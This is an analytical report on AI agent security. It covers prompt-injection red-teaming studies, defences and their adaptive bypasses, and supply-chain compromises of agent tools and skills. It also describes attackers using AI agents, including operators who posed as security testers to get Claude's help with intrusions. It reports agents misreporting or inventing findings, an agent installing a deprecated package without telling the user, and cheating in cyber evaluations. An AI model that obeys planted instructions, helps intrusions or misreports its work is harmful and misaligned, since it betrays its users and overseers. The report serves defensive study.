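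Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on many others. The researchers reran the 44 collected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Buyers can't rely on picking the most capable model, since CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not always more resistant.

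Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which tool call to aim for. That bound is reasonable for attackers as skilled as the participants, but newer work suggests that more skilled attackers exist.

By autumn 2026, attacks reused from the Gray Swan contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AI agents as attackers to test whether this meant prompt injection was nearly solved. Sixteen agents in eight teams shared notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 tries per scenario.

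In each of 100 scenarios, the attackers had to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's task. The call was usually harmless, such as logging a blood pressure reading while booking a tutoring session. Harmless orders test whether a model ignores orders it finds in documents, whereas it might refuse a harmful order only because it recognises the harm. The table gives the results with Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker.

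| Target model | Scenarios hijacked within 150 tries | Scenarios hijacked within 320 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Weaker Gemini models failed to hijack Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 tries. A developer that had tested only with those attackers would have reported a perfect score.

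These figures apply only to the models, not to finished products, because the team switched off Google's safety classifiers and every other defence outside the model. The attackers also got a score after each try, which a stranger sending emails would not. Google was comparing its own models with competitors', but it had prepared the attackers' list of strategies on an older Gemini, which if anything should have made the attacks more effective against Gemini.

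Success rates also vary by type of injection, which an average doesn't show. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections using synthetic documents. On average, they succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.8% against GPT-4o, a much older model. Attempts to override Claude's instructions never worked, and attempts to extract data worked 2% of the time, so some other type must have succeeded at a rate well above the average. Against GPT-4o, injections designed to falsify content succeeded every time.

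### Why a low success rate can mislead

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to hijack an agent has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the probability is 39%. At 0.1%, it reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts. An attacker can make that many attempts with little effort when each one is an email.

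Real attempts are not independent. When CAISI repeated each of the five attacks 25 times, average success rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts at 57% would have made success practically certain. This is probably because some combinations of task and attack almost always work and others almost never do. In the extreme case, an attack with a 1% average success rate could succeed every time in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the other 99, so repeating it would not raise the success rate.

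An attacker who learns from failures can become more likely to succeed on later tries. The swarm hijacked Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries. At a constant success rate per try, that would have grown to about 26% by 320 tries, but it reached 34%. With only 100 scenarios, this difference is merely suggestive, though it is what one would expect from agents that share notes. The 13% and 34% figures both correspond to a success rate of roughly one in a thousand per try, which sounds very safe even though the swarm hijacked the model in a third of scenarios. Similarly, participants in the earlier contest succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 0.5% of attempts, yet they found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios.

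An attacker can also target many victims instead of trying the same one repeatedly. If an injection has a 1% success rate and is emailed to 10,000 companies whose agents read their email, it will hijack agents at 100 companies on average. That average holds whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Defences inside and around the model

Most published defences try to stop the model from obeying the injected text. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025). Two were designed to stop jailbreaks, and the rest were designed wholly or partly to stop prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and kept searching until something worked. These adaptive attacks succeeded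 more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The simplest defences are to mark untrusted text or to repeat the user's request after it. Both methods held the success rates of AgentDojo's standard attacks to as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. The successful injections often presented the harmful task as a precondition for the user's own, so reminding the model of the user's task did not help. A year later, Kurakin and colleagues saw their strongest attacker use much the same tactic.

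Another approach is to train the model to ignore orders in documents. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, reportedly succeeded 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues raised that to 96%. They also attacked StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data in separate marked sections, and succeeded every time. These results support David C's point that training can imitate a boundary but does not enforce one.

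Training has nevertheless improved commercial models. Google DeepMind (2025) says it lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini without significantly affecting normal tasks, but acknowledges that no model is immune. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat favors the newer model, because some of the attacks were chosen for having worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for having worked on Gemini 3 Pro. But the difference between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon in the swarm test is too large to dismiss.

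The training seems to make agents only slightly less useful, at least by the developer's own account. The loss could grow if developers pushed the training much further, because people often want an agent to follow instructions in a document. An agent that ignored all such instructions could not install software according to the manual when a programmer asked, or do what a client's email requests when a manager asked.

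Filters try to detect injections before the model reads them, or bad outputs afterwards, without changing the model itself. Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four filters they tested more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard, the most resistant, 71% of the time. Their attack program could see the filter's confidence score, which helped it. Still, many of the successful injections looked like routine office notices, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of real office mail.

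Because most documents are harmless, even a filter with a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents a day, one of which contains an injection, and its filter catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. The filter will probably catch the injection, but it will also flag about 100 harmless documents a day. Someone then has to check all the flagged documents, or the agent has to leave them unread.

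MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the model twice, the second time asking it only to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the documents and not from the user. The second run adds computation, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 76% of the time, rising to 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

### Designs that limit what untrusted text can cause

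Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text, and to limit what can happen when it does. David C recommends ordinary software checks on what the system may do, and passes on a rule: while a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. A company would not let a stranger send files from its mailbox, so it should not let a model do so while the model is reading a stranger's email.

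CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, splits the work between two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the documents, and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the documents and extracts what the program needs, but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks that origin against a set of rules before each action.

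In the office example, the program might summarise each email and send simple replies to the sender's address. The stranger's sentence could distort the summary or the reply to the stranger. No wording could make the program attach the contract, because the program has no step that opens a file and an email cannot add one.

This approach makes the agent less flexible. The system cannot turn a request such as "do whatever the client's email asks" into a fixed program before reading the email. It must refuse, ask the user, or let the email's contents determine its actions, which brings back the risk of hijacking. Someone also has to write rules for each tool, and overly strict rules will block legitimate work.

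Under Meta's "Rule of Two", a guideline also from 2025, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The office assistant has all three. Its owner could limit it to email from trusted senders, take away its access to files and old messages, or have it draft replies for the worker to send. Each choice makes the assistant less useful, and the protection from the last depends on how carefully the worker checks the drafts.

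The rule is easy to apply but rough. Under it, an agent with no private data could still read a hostile web page and then post something damaging in its owner's name. A trusted sender may also forward a stranger's text or lose control of an email account.

Neither design ensures that what the agent writes is true. An injection can make the agent write a false summary without any forbidden tool call, and the office worker may act on that summary. This is a serious gap for agents that mainly produce reports or recommendations, such as the one that scores CVs.

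### How much protection this gives in practice

Outside attackers usually have a harder time than researchers. They may not know which model or tools a company uses, and they seldom see how close a failed attempt came to working. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice the attempts. But an attacker can avoid most of these problems by buying the same product and practising on it in private.

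In a small test closer to a real product, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service with all the outside defences on, using GLM-5.3 as the attacker. The swarm succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries, while an openly available attack tool succeeded in 2. With the defences off, the same attacker had hijacked the same model in about 89% of scenarios, but it had up to 150 tries and the goals were harmless. The outside defences probably account for some of the difference, though the test can't show how much.

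Training and filters therefore seem worth having against attackers who copy known injections, and most attackers may well do so. They inconvenience users little as long as the filter is not too strict. Developers have to keep updating them as attackers improve, and Google says it continually searches for new attacks on Gemini in Workspace, its office software. These defences may be enough for an agent that only summarises public web pages, since the worst likely result is a bad summary.

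They are not enough for an agent that reads strangers' messages and can also move money or send out files, because one successful attack may cost more than all the agent's work is worth. Such an agent needs limits that hold even when the model is fooled. For example, a company could let its purchasing agent pay only suppliers already on file, at account numbers that no email can change. A hijacked agent could not then pay the attacker directly, but it could still pay a real supplier for goods that never arrived.

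## What else around an agent can an attacker take over?

An attacker who cannot get a model to obey planted text can instead target the agent's tools, software packages, stored memory, access tokens, or other agents it works with. These lie outside the model, so training the model to resist planted text does little to protect them.

### The parts outside the model

Many agents get new abilities from add-ons, such as skills and MCP servers. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular job. An MCP server is a program that connects an agent to an outside service through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Attackers can publish malicious tools under names that resemble popular ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

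Agents sometimes choose add-ons themselves, including ones that are no longer maintained. The security company Glow studied coding sessions in which agents had installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). In 98% of these sessions, the agent had apparently supplied the server's name from its training data. Because the study covered only sessions involving abandoned servers, it does not show how often agents choose one. One agent looked up a package, learned that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. The most serious flaw in these servers lets an injection run any command on the user's machine, and the maintainers do not plan to fix it. Glow has not seen anyone exploit the flaws.

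Developers also build agents from ordinary software packages, which they download from public indexes such as PyPI and npm. Malicious code in a package can run during installation, before the agent has read anything.

Memory lets an attack outlast the task in which it began. If an injection in an email gets an agent to store a false note, for instance that a supplier has new bank details, it only has to work once, because the agent may reread the note weeks later, when nobody remembers the email. *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator ClawBeat, describes a cruder attack from September 2026, in which attackers put a credential stealer into a memory plug-in for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. The stealer ran when the agent started up or recalled a memory.

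An access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Services usually accept it from anyone who holds it. An agent that works across email, files and customer records may hold several tokens. An attacker who copies them can use those services directly, without manipulating the model.

### The purchasing agent, step by step

The Australian directorate's hypothetical purchasing agent shows how an attacker can get from a trivial tool to a company's money:

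1. The company gives the agent broad access and never reviews it.
2. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses, perhaps a currency converter. The tool cannot make payments, so nobody has guarded it closely.
3. The attacker puts carefully worded requests to the agent into the tool's results.
4. The agent changes a contract and approves a payment. The payment system checks whether this agent may approve payments, and it may.
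5. Other agents treat the payment as approved.

The company's mistake at step 2 was rating the tool by what it could do on its own. A currency converter that can send text to an agent with payment rights is almost as sensitive as the payment system.

Every entry in the log is accurate, so an investigator would have to know what the agent had read just before the theft to recognise it. The directorate and its partners therefore advise organisations to record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved.

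In a second scenario, a customer support agent uses a scheduling component from an outside vendor. The system sets the component's permissions at startup and never checks them again. An attacker who compromises the component uses those permissions to reach customer accounts, then moves on to the billing and refund agents because the company has not separated the agents from one another.

### Three documented cases

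EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025 that an outsider could email an employee text containing hidden instructions, which Copilot would read when the employee later asked it a question. Copilot would put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software would load the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft had restricted image loading to approved sites, but one of its own services on that list could fetch pages from other sites.

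In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call this the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. "Weaponized" is somewhat overstated, since only researchers are known to have used the injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no known attacks on customers. Attacks may have gone undetected, because the injection also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

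The Drift theft of August 2025 had many more victims. Customers of the sales software company Salesloft had connected its AI chat agent, Drift, to their Salesforce records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export data in bulk from many companies. Google's investigators knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

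On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. By then the attacker had searched the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys, which the affected companies had to replace themselves. The chat agent was useful to the attacker because it had access to so many companies' data, and Larsen and colleagues describe no manipulation of its model.

The third case is ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills on it and found 341 that were malicious, of which 335 seemed to come from a single campaign. By 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that another team attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, and that anyone with an account more than a week old could publish.

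*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% had instructions telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. In Koi's audit, the prerequisite was usually malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

Nobody seems to know how many people lost data. Download figures are a poor guide because the attackers inflated them to make their skills look popular. ClawHub seems to have had a higher share of malicious skills than other sources. *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes a wider survey of 98,380 skills from public registries, in which researchers confirmed only 157, or 0.16%, as malicious, though that figure leaves out any malicious skills they did not confirm.

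ClawHub removed or flagged the early skills and began scanning new ones. But Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five more malicious skills between February and May 2026 that the scanners had not blocked. One hid its malware in a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler, which put the file over the scanners' size limits. Another contained no conventional malware but made the agent recommend financial products through links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

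### How compromise spreads between agents

Agents that work together often pass each other plain text. If an attacker plants an instruction in something one agent reads, that agent's summary may repeat it, and a second agent may obey it using access that the first never had. A false statement can also spread without any instruction. For example, a research agent may wrongly report that a supplier is genuine, and the purchasing agent may then pay it. An attacker who steals one agent's token can also write to other agents in its name.

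In February 2026, an attacker used a stolen credential to tamper with Cline, a coding agent. The attacker put an injection into the title of a bug report, used the AI bot that sorted those reports to steal the token for publishing Cline's software, and released a version that also installed OpenClaw, another agent. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). A researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) considered the impact low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its main service. Although three agents were involved, neither Cline nor OpenClaw had trusted another agent's output, and after fooling the bot the attacker relied on ordinary token theft.

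There is less evidence of compromise spreading through agents' messages. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, cites research by Peigné and colleagues on jailbreaks that pass from one agent to another. He also argues that false information and poisoned data could spread quickly through networks of agents that mostly do not exist yet, and that agents in them might collude through hidden messages or divide an attack into steps that each look harmless. He calls these problems understudied and his classification of them preliminary. The Australian directorate and its partners also warn of cascading failures, but illustrate them with an invented scenario.

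Schroeder de Witt suggests borrowing tools from the study of epidemics, and even a very simple model is useful. Suppose each compromised agent sends its output to k others, and each of those obeys the planted instruction with probability p. On average it compromises kp more agents. If kp is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of

1 / (1 − kp)

agents, counting the first. With k = 20 and p = 1%, that is 1.25 agents. With p = 10%, kp is 2, and the instruction could spread through much of the network.

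The model assumes that agents are fooled independently of one another. But a company's agents may all run on the same AI model, and a message that fools one copy will probably fool many of the others. The value of p is also uncertain, because most tests measure how often agents obey text in emails and web pages, and an agent may be more willing to obey another agent.

### Which defences would have stopped which attacks

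The Australian directorate and its partners recommend lists of approved tools, short-lived credentials, separated environments and a fresh permission check at each call. Nobody has rerun these attacks with the defences in place, so the judgements in the table are based on the published accounts.

| Attack | Approved tools and versions | Short-lived credentials | Separated environments | Fresh check at each call |
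| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchasing agent (hypothetical) | Only if the attacker changed the tool's code | No | Protects other agents, not the payments | Yes, if it examines the payment itself |
| EchoLeak | No | No | Yes, if outside email cannot mix with internal files | Probably not |
| Drift | No | Partly | Partly | Only if it notices unusual exports |
| ClawHub skills | Yes, if someone vets them properly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly not |
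| Cline | Yes, for users who install only vetted versions | Probably | Yes, if the bot cannot reach publishing secrets | Probably not |

A list of approved tools blocks those nobody should have installed, so it is the best defence against the ClawHub skills. It does not protect against Drift, which customers chose deliberately. The list also has to specify versions, because software that was harmless when approved can change. Attackers have cloned skills and added malicious code later, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

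On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, both containing a credential stealer. PyPI, which distributes the toolkit, quarantined the first after 31 minutes and the second after about eight, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. At the usual rate of about 287 downloads an hour, fewer than 200 people would have downloaded them. A company that waited a day to vet new versions would have avoided both.

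Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that Cline replaced its permanent publishing token with temporary ones after the February attack. Short-lived access tokens alone would have done little to stop the Drift thief, because he had also stolen refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens. The malicious code in Microsoft's toolkit also tried to get new tokens from cloud services, although Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed that it received any. An attacker who can run code on a machine that is allowed to request tokens may be able to request them himself instead of stealing them.

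Separation limits what an attacker can reach. Someone who ran OpenClaw on a spare computer with no passwords or wallets would have lost little to the ClawHub malware, though the agent could still have passed on the commission links. For Copilot, Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails apart from internal documents, though its answers would then miss relevant emails. But separation only protects against code that runs inside the boundary. Tensorlake sells isolated environments for agents, and in October 2026 an attacker put malware into the package that developers install to use them. The malware ran during installation, on the developer's own machine, outside the isolated environment, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026).

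A fresh check at each call would have stopped the attacker in the customer support scenario, who relied on old approvals. It would not have protected the purchasing company if it only confirmed that the agent was allowed to approve payments. The check would have to compare the payment with something the attacker cannot change, such as a signed order. EchoLeak is harder to catch, because the employee was entitled to read the data and the image came through an approved site. Software would have to track where data came from and where it was going, as CaMeL does.

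## How far do attackers use AI agents to break into systems?

Attackers also run their own agents. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

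### The GTG-1002 campaign

A human operator entered a target. Software the group had written then split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators claimed to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. They relied mostly on open-source security tools and wrote little malware.

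Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The percentage is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not publish a formula. A conventional scanner that tests thousands of addresses would also score highly on a count of actions. Claude's use for work that normally takes some judgement was newer. It wrote exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), worked out which credentials opened which systems, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value.

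Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported having credentials that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

CyberScoop reported that outside experts were divided. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that some doubted the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

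The lack of published evidence is a better objection than LeCun's charge about motive, which does not settle whether the break-ins happened. Anthropic named no victims and released no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other companies could look for in their own logs. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that he could not disclose everything that pointed to China. Outsiders therefore have to take the attribution and the 80 to 90% figure largely on trust. The method is easier to believe, because researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

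### State and criminal cases in 2026

The evidence from 2026 is stronger because it comes from several companies and governments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes indicators of compromise, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe. Anthropic considers the activity consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. The operator's agents monitored whether security products had detected his malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow attackers by forcing them to build new tools, but here agents did much of the rebuilding.

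Criminals worked in similar ways. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters breached a software provider and later collected over 2,100 sets of access tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all the work. Affiliates also stole victims' keys to AI services and used them to run further attacks, so the victims paid for the computation and the activity appeared under their names.

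Google found a system that launches exploits without human approval. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system, called exploit_agent, compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch to work out which flaw the patch fixed, then writes and runs an exploit for that flaw. Google found it on a server that the operator had left exposed, alongside data stolen from victims.

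Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026). The automation covered the steps from patch to attack, but a person still built the system and apparently took an interest in French websites. A comment in the system's configuration called it a pilot. Google also says that current tools of this kind "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch.

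Less skilled attackers can download similar tools. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source agent framework that attackers had used since at least August against financial, government, technology and other organisations. According to an FBI statement in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), ARTEX lets people with little technical expertise attack several targets at once. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked another framework, CyberStrikeAI, to a break-in at an internet provider. The attacker planted web shells, small programs that allow remote control, on three servers within 13 minutes.

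Most of these attackers got in using familiar methods, such as stolen credentials and unpatched software. Agents mainly let them work faster and attack more targets. Nicholas Butts, a policy director at Microsoft, made much the same point in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, adding that state hackers' experiments with AI were still far from matching the best humans.

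Nobody has a reliable count of such attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year, but one attacker can hold many accounts, and Anthropic sees only the use of its own models. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks involving AI agents in November. Four had succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). These five cases are not a reliable guide to how often such attacks succeed, because victims are less likely to notice a failed attack or to learn that an agent carried it out.

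### What models can do in a simulated network

In laboratory tests, researchers can count an agent's failures as well as its successes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The agent starts without credentials inside a network of about 20 computers. It has to find vulnerable machines, steal credentials, move between parts of the network and copy data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the agent has a standard set of hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

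In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview.

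| Model | Runs that completed all 32 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* had earlier reported AISI's result for GPT-5.5 as two of ten. Differences this small mean little. If a model finishes three of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. For six of ten, it is about 26% to 88%, so even the improvement in Mythos Preview could be partly luck. The later version of Mythos Preview also finished AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial systems, in three of ten runs.

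AISI's range has no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks it already has access to. AISI said it would build defended ranges, but its blog listed no results from one as of 25 November 2026.

A simple calculation shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a probability d of triggering an alarm that gets the attacker thrown out, independently of the others. The probability of getting through all of them is

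(1 − d)³²

This is about 52% when d = 2%, 19% when d = 5%, and 3% when d = 10%. A model that finishes 60% of its runs on the undefended range would finish about 12% when d = 5%. Real alarms are not independent, and security teams ignore many of them, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small risks of detection add up over a long attack.

The range also does not measure how often real attacks occur or succeed. That depends on how many people try, which targets they choose and how often they get into a network, whereas AISI's agent starts inside one. The range could underestimate the danger in some ways, because real attackers can pick the weakest of thousands of companies. They also often need far fewer than 32 steps, as in the Drift case, where the thief used stolen tokens.

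Results vary between ranges too. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent running on Opus 4.6 took over two undefended simulated environments, but the same model never finished AISI's. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some high scores may include successes by unintended routes.

Results on real software are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real systems without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days (flaws previously unknown to the software's maker), including some in widely used software. But it left most medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the hardest category.

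Any of these results could soon be out of date because progress has been fast. AISI separately measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long they take a human. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, but they solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so AISI can no longer use them to measure by how much.

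### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and think it could favour defenders later. Attackers need to find only one way in, while defenders have to protect every system. AI can speed up reconnaissance, finding flaws and writing deceptive messages, but patching often requires several teams to coordinate and check that an update breaks nothing. Over the longer term, continuous AI-driven defence and better-designed systems could give defenders the advantage if investment is sustained.

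Withers (2025), of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued in *Tipping the Scales* that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but that this could change and the outcome was "not predetermined". In September 2025, he saw only early signs that AI systems could carry out complex attacks alone, but Mythos Preview finished AISI's range seven months later.

Attackers' advantage seems clearest in the speed of patching. A published patch helps an agent write an exploit because it shows where the flaw was. If a company installs patches 14 days after their release and attackers need 10 days to turn a patch into an exploit, the company is exposed for four days. If an agent needs only five hours, the company is exposed for almost 14 days, or almost seven if it halves its patching time.

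AI can also help defenders find flaws faster, but the Australian government guide *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* notes that finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. More discoveries can also add to the backlog of unfixed flaws. According to Help Net Security, Google found that disclosures of flaws nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, against a monthly average of 8 in 2025, though a single month is weak evidence of a trend and the count does not show how many involved AI. Defenders also lose time to fake exploits. After the developers of the PHP programming language patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one.

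The cost of finding flaws is less one-sided. Withers worries that the strongest models may be too expensive for defenders to use on all their systems, while attackers can afford to use them on a few. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one full run on its cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. If examining a real system cost the same, a company would pay $425,000 to examine 5,000 systems, while an attacker would pay $1,700 to examine 20 of them.

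But the price depends heavily on the model. The same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. At the lowest price, the company could examine everything for about $6,000, though with a weaker model that would miss more. Withers' argument also applies better to a company's own settings and software than to widely used products. When the maker of a common product finds and fixes a flaw, one search protects every customer who installs the patch.

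An AI agent's errors probably matter less to attackers than to defenders, as Withers also argues. An agent that invents a password wastes an attacker's time, as happened in the GTG-1002 campaign, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network could hurt patients. Attackers can therefore give their agents more freedom.

Restricted access is meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic announced the restricted Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI labs and other companies. The restriction seems to have had some effect. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models in the cases it investigated up to August 2026. One criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days,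 trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. However, Anthropic may have missed some misuse, and the attackers it caught caused serious damage with its more widely available models.

The head start may be short. AISI found that the best open-weight models, those with downloadable weights, trailed the strongest closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A developer has no more control over a model whose weights it has published than over a stolen copy. Unauthorised distillation could shorten the lag further.

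AISI cautions that open models may not match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. An evaluation that NIST published supports this. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, never achieved the most serious type of exploit in 41 attempts, while the strongest models averaged 20 out of 41.

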